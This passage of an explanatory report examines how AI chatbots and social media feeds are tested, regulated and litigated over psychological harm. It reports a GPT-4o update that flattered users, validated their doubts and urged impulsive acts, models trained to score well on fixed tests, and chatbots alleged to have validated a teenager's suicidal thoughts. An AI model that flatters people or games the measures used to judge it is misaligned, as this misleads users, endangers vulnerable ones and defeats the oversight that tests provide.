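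Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts without real users, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

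Experienced staff also talked to the candidate in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some felt something was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Despite its staff's unease, OpenAI went with the favourable figures and released the update.

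OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

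The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates that way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first and announce subtle updates. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

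One episode is not enough to conclude that intuition beats measurement, because it doesn't show how often testers dislike an update that turns out fine. An outside laboratory also couldn't reproduce a "vibe check", and a company that disagreed with the verdict would have good reason to contest it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Thumbs-up ratings were a reasonable guide to quality while OpenAI only observed them, but training the model to earn approval weakened the link between ratings and quality.

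Suppose, for illustration, that users approve of 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and that flattery raises each figure by 20 percentage points. A model that doesn't flatter and is right 80 per cent of the time gets 64 per cent approval. If training makes it flatter everyone, its approval rises to 84 per cent with no gain in accuracy. That is higher than the 70 per cent approval of a model that is always right but never flatters.

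The A/B test could not expose this problem because, much like the training, it relied on whether people liked the answers and came back. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have got the same misleading result, only more precisely.

A certificate could go wrong in the same way. If a regulator published a fixed set of prompts and a pass mark, providers could train their models to do well on those prompts. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into their model's training, its benchmark scores improved, but it kept encouraging harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

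Kettle makers, like AI providers, design their products to pass the test, but the current measured in a kettle test is so closely tied to the danger of electric shock that the easiest way to pass is to insulate the kettle properly. The weaker the link between a test score and harm, the more ways a provider has to improve the score without reducing the harm. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the test prompts secret, changing them often and measuring outcomes that providers do not use in training.

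### Which obstacles better testing can remove

Some of these obstacles are matters of quantity, and money and patience can largely overcome them. Others remain however many people take part.

| Obstacle | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is rare | Larger trials; staged release with a comparison group | Some people come to harm before the result is clear |
| Gains and losses cancel out | Larger samples of groups chosen in advance | Someone must weigh one person's gain against another's loss |
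| Harm develops slowly | Longer trials | The product may change before the trial ends |
| User and chatbot adapt to each other | Long test conversations; trials with real users | Testers can sample only some of the possible conversations |
| The company updates the product | Retesting; staged release; monitoring | Someone must decide which changes need a new test |
| Providers train towards the test | Secret, changing tests; independent outcomes | Providers still gain from finding gaps |
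| Nobody has agreed what to count or how much to allow | More evidence can inform the choice | Lawmakers, regulators or courts must make it |

The remedies can conflict. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If researchers running a year-long trial let participants receive each update, they would not know which version caused an effect. If they kept everyone on the original version, they would get a precise result for a product that was no longer on sale. Testing a design feature, such as expressed affection or memory of past chats, may be more useful because the findings are more likely to apply to later versions.

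Monitoring after release can detect a change in users without showing what caused it. If signs of distress among users rise by a tenth in December, the cause could be an update, the time of year or a change in who uses the product. A company can isolate the update's effect by keeping a random share of users on the old version for a few months, but those users must wait for improvements, including safety fixes. The company also has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test had a comparison group, but the company measured approval and return visits rather than harm.

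## How authorities have judged the effects of recommendation feeds

Social media companies used people's approval and return visits to tune their products long before chatbot makers did. A recommendation feed is an AI system that predicts which posts or videos a person will watch, like or share, and shows those first. No law requires a company to certify a feed before release. European regulators and American juries have instead judged feeds that hundreds of millions of people already use.

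### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that stem from the design or use of their services. They must also do so before adding any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. As under the AI Act, they must consider both the severity and the probability of the risks.

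One of the listed risks is "serious negative consequences" to a person's physical and mental wellbeing. Companies must also examine how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. The European Commission can demand internal data to check compliance and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

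The law counts any actual or foreseeable negative effect on the protection of minors, but for the wellbeing of users in general it counts only serious consequences. It doesn't define seriousness, wellbeing or addiction, so it is hard to say whether an adult who stays up an hour late watching videos most nights has suffered a serious consequence.

Each platform writes its own assessment, and outside readers found fault with the early ones. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that Facebook's and Instagram's reports discussed wellbeing but did not adequately address how Meta's product features could encourage harmful use. Liberties and EPD, networks that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, complained that the reports lacked data on whether the platforms' safeguards worked.

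### Three preliminary findings

In 2026 the European Commission issued three preliminary findings about the psychological effects of feeds. A preliminary finding sets out a suspected breach, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. The Commission describes the first two, on addictive design, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The third concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed responds to a user's interest in a subject by recommending more and more of it. The Commission summarises that case in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, and Martin (2026) reports what officials told journalists about it in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*.

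| | TikTok, 6 February | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | The same four | The "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user engages with |
| What the company allegedly neglected | Minors' night-time use; how often people open the app | Minors' night-time use; how tuning reels and stories could lead to compulsive use | Proper analysis of repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image |
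| Safeguards criticised | Time limits that users easily dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill | The same, plus wellbeing tips on a separate page | Mixing other videos into the feed; refreshing it; the "not interested" button |
| Evidence | Risk reports, internal data and documents, the company's answers, published research, expert interviews | The same kinds | Internal data and documents; about 20,000 videos, analysed with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts |
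| Changes sought | Disabling infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night; a different recommender system | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks; recommendations less geared to engagement | Recommendations based on what users say they want instead of how long they watch |

The first two cases concern how long and how often people use the apps, while the third concerns what they watch. According to Martin, investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as ones labelled "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that one such video can be harmless while hundreds in a row damage a vulnerable viewer. A moderator who checks videos one at a time would therefore approve every video in a harmful sequence.

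The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision in any of the three cases. Its case against X, formerly Twitter, took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, the February case would end in July 2027 and the November case in spring 2028, not counting any appeal. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. A fine of six per cent of that would be about $11 billion.

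### Faulting an assessment without proving an injury

The Commission has to show that a company overlooked relevant evidence about its users or relied on safeguards that don't work. It does not have to identify a teenager whom autoplay made depressed, just as a food inspector can penalise a restaurant for leaving raw chicken in the sun without finding a customer who fell ill.

This avoids the obstacles that make trials before release fail, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for rare or slow harm to appear, or work out how a particular child would have fared without the app. The company also can't credibly claim to lack data, since its servers record every session.

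Some of the alleged failures are quite easy to check. If 95 per cent of teenagers dismiss a reminder to take a break and then watch for as long as before, the reminder has failed, whether or not social media causes depression. A tester can also press "not interested" on fifty videos about dieting and count how many more the feed shows over the next week.

The method does not establish the size of the harm, and a platform can ignore an indicator of risk without causing damage. Daher (2026), in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, reports that a Commission spokesperson called TikTok "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds use most after midnight. That partly reflects TikTok's popularity. For example, if 4 per cent of an app's 10 million teenage users are awake on it at 1 a.m., it has 400,000 users at that hour. A smaller app with 1 million teenage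 users has only 200,000 if 20 per cent are awake on it, although its users are five times as likely to be losing sleep.

The spokesperson also said that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. This is a better indicator, because so many hours must displace something. But it doesn't show whether those children would otherwise have slept, met friends or opened another app. The Commission's proposed changes would help much more if TikTok displaces sleep or time with friends than if it displaces another app.

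The Commission has not set a threshold comparable to the safe storage temperature a food inspector uses, such as a number of minutes of use after midnight above which a platform must act. A company that studied night-time use carefully and judged the risk tolerable could therefore still disagree with the Commission about the result.

### Test accounts and withheld safeguards

Researchers can examine a feed from outside by opening accounts, giving each an age and a pattern of interests, and recording what the platform recommends. Amnesty International did this with accounts posing as children who had watched a few sad videos. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in less than an hour, some of the feeds filled with depressive videos, including some about suicidal thoughts.

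Experiments with test accounts are good evidence of what the feed can do, and others can repeat them. But a test account, like a simulated patient, has no mood, so these experiments can't show whether the feed makes people feel worse. Only the platform's viewing records could show how often real users end up in such a feed.

The Commission's investigators told journalists that they had not needed the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law. But TikTok has a right to examine and challenge the evidence, and it will need enough detail to check whether the test accounts behaved like real users.

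TikTok itself may hold much stronger evidence. Martin describes the company's internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, which Bloomberg first reported. Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom the company withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

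Nobody can tell from his death alone whether the changes would have saved him. But comparing the whole control group with other users would show how much the changes reduced such exposure, if TikTok chose the group at random. Linking both groups to health records could also show an effect on self-harm. Keeping a control group, however, left a tenth of users without a protection that TikTok had already built.

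### The companies' replies and the legal objections

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. It called the Commission's statements in November "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see. Meta has denied similar allegations by American states. Edward Taelman, a lawyer quoted by Daher, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less attractive app.

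Julian Morgan makes a more detailed legal argument in *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. He accepts that design which exploits compulsive use does serious harm, but doubts that the Commission can punish it under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. EU law allows sanctions only under rules clear enough for people to foresee what they require. The DSA does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and a company could not easily have deduced from a duty to reduce systemic risk that it must turn autoplay off by default. The Commission could first have issued guidelines on addictive design, as it did on protecting minors.

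Morgan suspects that the Commission's main aim is not to win in court, and he calls its approach "press-release governance". A preliminary finding lets the Commission make specific demands years before a judge can rule on them, and Meta may prefer offering some changes to fighting. It also lets the Commission look decisive while member states debate banning teenagers from social media.

His legal objection seems stronger against the remedies than against the findings. A recital of the DSA mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so a platform could foresee that it should study children's use at night, though it could hardly foresee which buttons to remove. The Commission has not yet punished anyone for addictive design, because the procedure lets each company respond first. But the accusation is public from the start, and many people will have forgotten the case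 by the time a court decides it.

Campaigners who want tougher enforcement also complain that the rules are vague. Dittmer objects that the DSA requires regulators to prove non-compliance without first setting clear standards, and wants companies to be required to prove that their designs are safe. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, attributes this vagueness to the law itself, which requires companies to manage risks to values, such as wellbeing, that people define differently.

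In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose a definition with two conditions. The platform must capture excessive attention, judged by time and exposure to intense content, and users' autonomy, health or social life must also be damaged. Including autonomy helps a regulator because people can lose control of their time without having a diagnosable illness. Someone would still have to decide how much time is excessive.

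Legislation could remove some of the doubt by restricting a specific design feature. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. An inspector could check compliance by examining the system's inputs, without measuring users' moods. But lawmakers would still need reasons to think the rule protects children, and those reasons depend on questions that scientists dispute.

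### Does social media cause poor mental health?

Depression and self-harm among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. In *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2024) blames phones and social media for the rise. Candice Odgers (2024), reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that most of the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

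Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's staged opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), compared changes in students' health surveys at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Lonely students did not choose when their college joined, so loneliness is unlikely to explain the difference.

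An average shift of that size can still matter. If depression scores followed a bell curve and 10 per cent of students were above some cut-off, worsening every score by 0.085 standard deviations would put about 11.6 per cent above it, or about 16,000 more students per million. The study is less informative about today's products, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006.

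Researchers have since run randomised experiments that paid people to stop using the apps. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 American users before the 2020 election. Among people who gave up Facebook for six weeks, a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations compared with people who gave it up for one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. These gains are small, and the participants were adults who knew which app they had given up.

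Sceptics can point to equally large studies. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. However, their measures combined social media with other screen use, and a weak average relationship could hide serious harm to a few teenagers.

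In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and could not distinguish their average effect from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that some of the experiments tested very short breaks from social media, during which people may feel worse because they miss the app. The US National Academies, in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that it can harm some adolescents.

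On balance, the experiments indicate that social media probably harms adults slightly on average. They don't show how much it has contributed to the rise in teenage depression, and it may have contributed very little. They are also a poor guide to the effects of the Commission's remedies, such as switching off autoplay, because participants gave up a whole platform.

In a large experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with chronological order, and people spent much less time on both. This supports the first part of the Commission's reasoning, that a feed's design drives how much people use it. The study was about politics, so it leaves open whether the extra time makes people unhappy. A platform could test both parts on consenting users in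 a few months.

### Los Angeles: one user's injury

An American jury had to decide whether the apps had injured a particular person, a question the Commission can avoid. A young woman sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, in Los Angeles, saying she had become addicted to their platforms as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded her $6 million.

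Under Californian law, the plaintiff had to show that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in her harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. She did not have to show that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one. Meta argued that she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. A jury could accept that and still find for her if it thought the apps had made things worse.

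Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, testified for the plaintiff that people can become addicted to social media. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". Researchers have not settled how to define social media addiction, but the jury only had to decide whether these products had harmed this user.

Jurors also heard about Project Myst, an internal Meta survey. It found that parental supervision had little to do with how well teenagers could control their use, which undermines the defence that parents can manage the problem. It also found that teenagers with difficult lives had more trouble with control. Meta could use that result to blame difficult lives, while the plaintiff could use it to argue that the company knew who was most at risk.

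An internal document can prove what a company knew without proving that the effect is real. Court filings by American school districts describe another Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed, which is a fair criticism because participants knew they had quit. But such a result gives a company a reason to run a better study, and whether it did so is relevant to whether it was negligent.

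Jurors' impressions of witnesses also mattered. According to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible, which the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, attributed to catching him off guard. Cross-examination can expose evasive answers that no laboratory test would look for. But because the verdict depended partly on how a witness came across, a different jury or a better-prepared witness might have led to a different verdict on the same feed.

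The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. These shares divide the blame between the companies and do not measure how much of her distress came from the apps. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed the next month (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is also challenging the result (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

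### The states' cases and the settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual exploitation. Because the state did not have to show that one app caused one child's depression, the case resembles the Commission's more than the Los Angeles trial, although the jury could impose a penalty immediately.

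A much larger case, brought by many states against Meta in a federal court in California, ended without a verdict. The states alleged that Meta intentionally made its products addictive. The judge sent the case to an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Four states went to trial first. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta settled with more than fifty attorneys general on 26 August, less than ten days into the trial. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing.

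Meta settled before its evidence could be fully tested. As Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Zuckerberg did not testify. No jury had to decide whether Instagram harms teenagers in general. The size of the payment is weak evidence on that question. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a long trial would damage its reputation and share price whatever the result.

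Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
- the option of a feed without personalised recommendations

The DSA lacks fixed limits like these, which an inspector could check in an afternoon. But the limits were negotiated, and little scientific evidence supports the two-hour figure. Sumit Sharma (2026), in *Two Reasons Meta's Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win*, cites a survey in which teenagers averaged 1.2 hours a day on Instagram and Facebook together, and expects the limit to affect only the heaviest users. Those users may need it most, and many teenagers could be spending three or four hours a day even if the average is 1.2. One of the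 few experiments on time limits, run by Melissa Hunt and colleagues in 2018 with only 143 participants, found that students became less lonely and depressed when they kept to about half an hour a day across three apps.

The states also gained a financial interest in spreading these terms, because $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on its competitors making similar commitments (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Commission officials say their November case addresses the recommendation system in more depth than the Alabama agreement.

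Critics doubt that American courts would have let a legislature impose some of these terms, because the Constitution protects speech. Morgan makes a similar prediction about the Commission's demands. In both places, negotiation may lead companies to change their feeds before any court has decided what the law requires or researchers have shown which changes help.

More individual trials are due in California. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. This evidence could prejudice jurors against a family, but if it is excluded, they would have to decide what caused a teenager's distress without knowing about one of the most plausible causes.

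## How regulators and courts have judged chatbots

Lawyers and regulators can bring more detailed evidence against chatbot makers than against social media companies, because a chatbot's records contain both sides of a conversation and often the user's own account of how they felt, while a feed's records show which videos a person watched. Most cases against chatbot makers are still undecided, and some of the clearest results so far do not address whether a chatbot caused psychological harm.

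### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

Replika is an app that lets people design a virtual friend or partner and talk to it. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered its American maker, Luka, to stop using Italian users' data. The Garante worried that an app meant to influence people's moods could be risky for children and emotionally fragile adults. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, but on grounds that did not depend on anyone's mood:

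- Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data, meaning one of the reasons EU law accepts, such as consent or a contract.
- Its privacy policy did not adequately explain what it did with the data.
- It had no way of checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

An official can check all of this by reading the company's documents and opening an account. In early 2023 the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Luka later added an age check, but the Garante tested it and found it deficient. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, calls age verification the most immediate compliance test for companion apps.

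The fine is much easier to defend in court than a finding that Replika makes people dependent, and a working age check would keep out some of the users the Garante worried about. But the fine doesn't resolve the Garante's original concern, because a companion app could meet all these duties and still make a lonely adult lonelier, and a poor privacy policy doesn't prevent an app from doing its users good.

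### Orders to hand over information

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies:

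- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for negative effects before and after release
- limit harm to children and enforce age limits
- inform users and parents about the risks
- use or share personal information from conversations

Answers to such questions can show what a company knew and when, which no outside test can establish. For instance, if a company had found more distress among users of a flattering version of its chatbot than among users of another version, the FTC could demand that result. But the FTC can't obtain results from a comparison the company never made, so firms that avoid studying harm have less to disclose.

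The process is also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not appear to have published a report on companion chatbots yet.

The agency has since opened an investigation that could lead to penalties. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported the investigation in September 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the agency had not said what conduct it was examining. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. The headline of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the subpoenas may have little to do with companionship.

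American states have similar powers. In June 2026, several subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and cited its existing protections.

Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge as false advertising in a broad sense. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite the company's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and say it broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

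A state can prove that a company broke a public promise without proving that ChatGPT made a particular child depressed. Some of the promises are easy to check, since records should show how much computing power went to safety research. A claim that a product is safe is harder to check, because the product can be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent readings of the evidence.

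### The Raine transcripts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August (Arshad, 2025). According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

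The complaint cites OpenAI's own moderation data. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week in April. If those figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger while there was time to act. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a suicide helpline.

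OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18.

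Both sides' numbers can be correct. A chatbot might recommend a helpline 100 times and undo the advice in its next reply, so a judge or jury would have to read what followed each recommendation. Words that no keyword filter would flag can also matter. A Lebanese father in another suit against OpenAI told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions, and that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that a good character would make him suffer.

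In October 2025 the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm conversations that February. The rise in Adam's flagged messages between December and April is consistent with this claim, but also with an illness that was getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could test whether the new rules made ChatGPT's replies worse in general by comparing its replies to many distressed users just before and after the change. That comparison would not show whether Adam would have survived under the old rules.

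As in the Los Angeles social media case, the family may have to prove only a substantial contribution. But American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of causation. There are exceptions, and the parties will no doubt argue over them.

### Design defects, and whether ChatGPT is a product

The Raines bring claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused an injury can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof resembles the one in discrimination cases, except that the plaintiff must first prove causation.

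The rule applies only to products. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that its design choices are product defects. In a brief attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability.

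These features are easier to examine than a boy's state of mind. A tester can switch off memory and see how the replies change, and a company's documents may show why it added the feature. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm. If so, the company would struggle to argue that it had no practical alternative.

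The research described earlier helps both sides. OpenAI could cite the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots made people more attached but had no discernible effect on their emotional health. The families could answer that an average over two thousand adults is weak evidence about one suicidal teenager, and cite the finding by Moore and colleagues that models more often failed to discourage self-harm in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The post confirms the weakness but doesn't establish whether the company knew about it in April.

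No jury has yet decided between these arguments. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve suits, including one by the Raines, who had opposed combining them, and paused them until a new judge took over. In July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December he had 33 cases.

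Combining the suits lets Schulman decide once whether ChatGPT is a product, but he must decide causation separately for each user because their histories and conversations differed. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases won't resolve all its claims. The ruling does not address what ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

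### Character.AI: a settlement, then bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, Dawn reports.

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. OpenAI's opponents can cite both points, although a federal ruling in Florida doesn't bind a state judge in California.

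The court never decided what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News reports that four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, were also settled, and that the terms were not available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

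Character.AI's settlement, like Meta's with the states, is poor evidence of causation, and its terms are undisclosed, so they give other companies no rule to follow. In November 2025, before settling, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, possibly because of the litigation. Nobody has shown whether the teenagers who lost access are now better off, lonelier, or using another app.

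On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself while it keeps operating. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and planned to shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

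Character.AI's bankruptcy had causes besides lawsuits. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs alongside possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, emphasises how fast the company was losing money.

Judging products after harm has occurred also works less well when the company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must share whatever is left with other creditors. A family that discovers the harm late may prove its claim but recover little money.

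### What OpenAI knew about a flagged account

Internal records matter most when the company had a chance to intervene. On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims sued OpenAI in April, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

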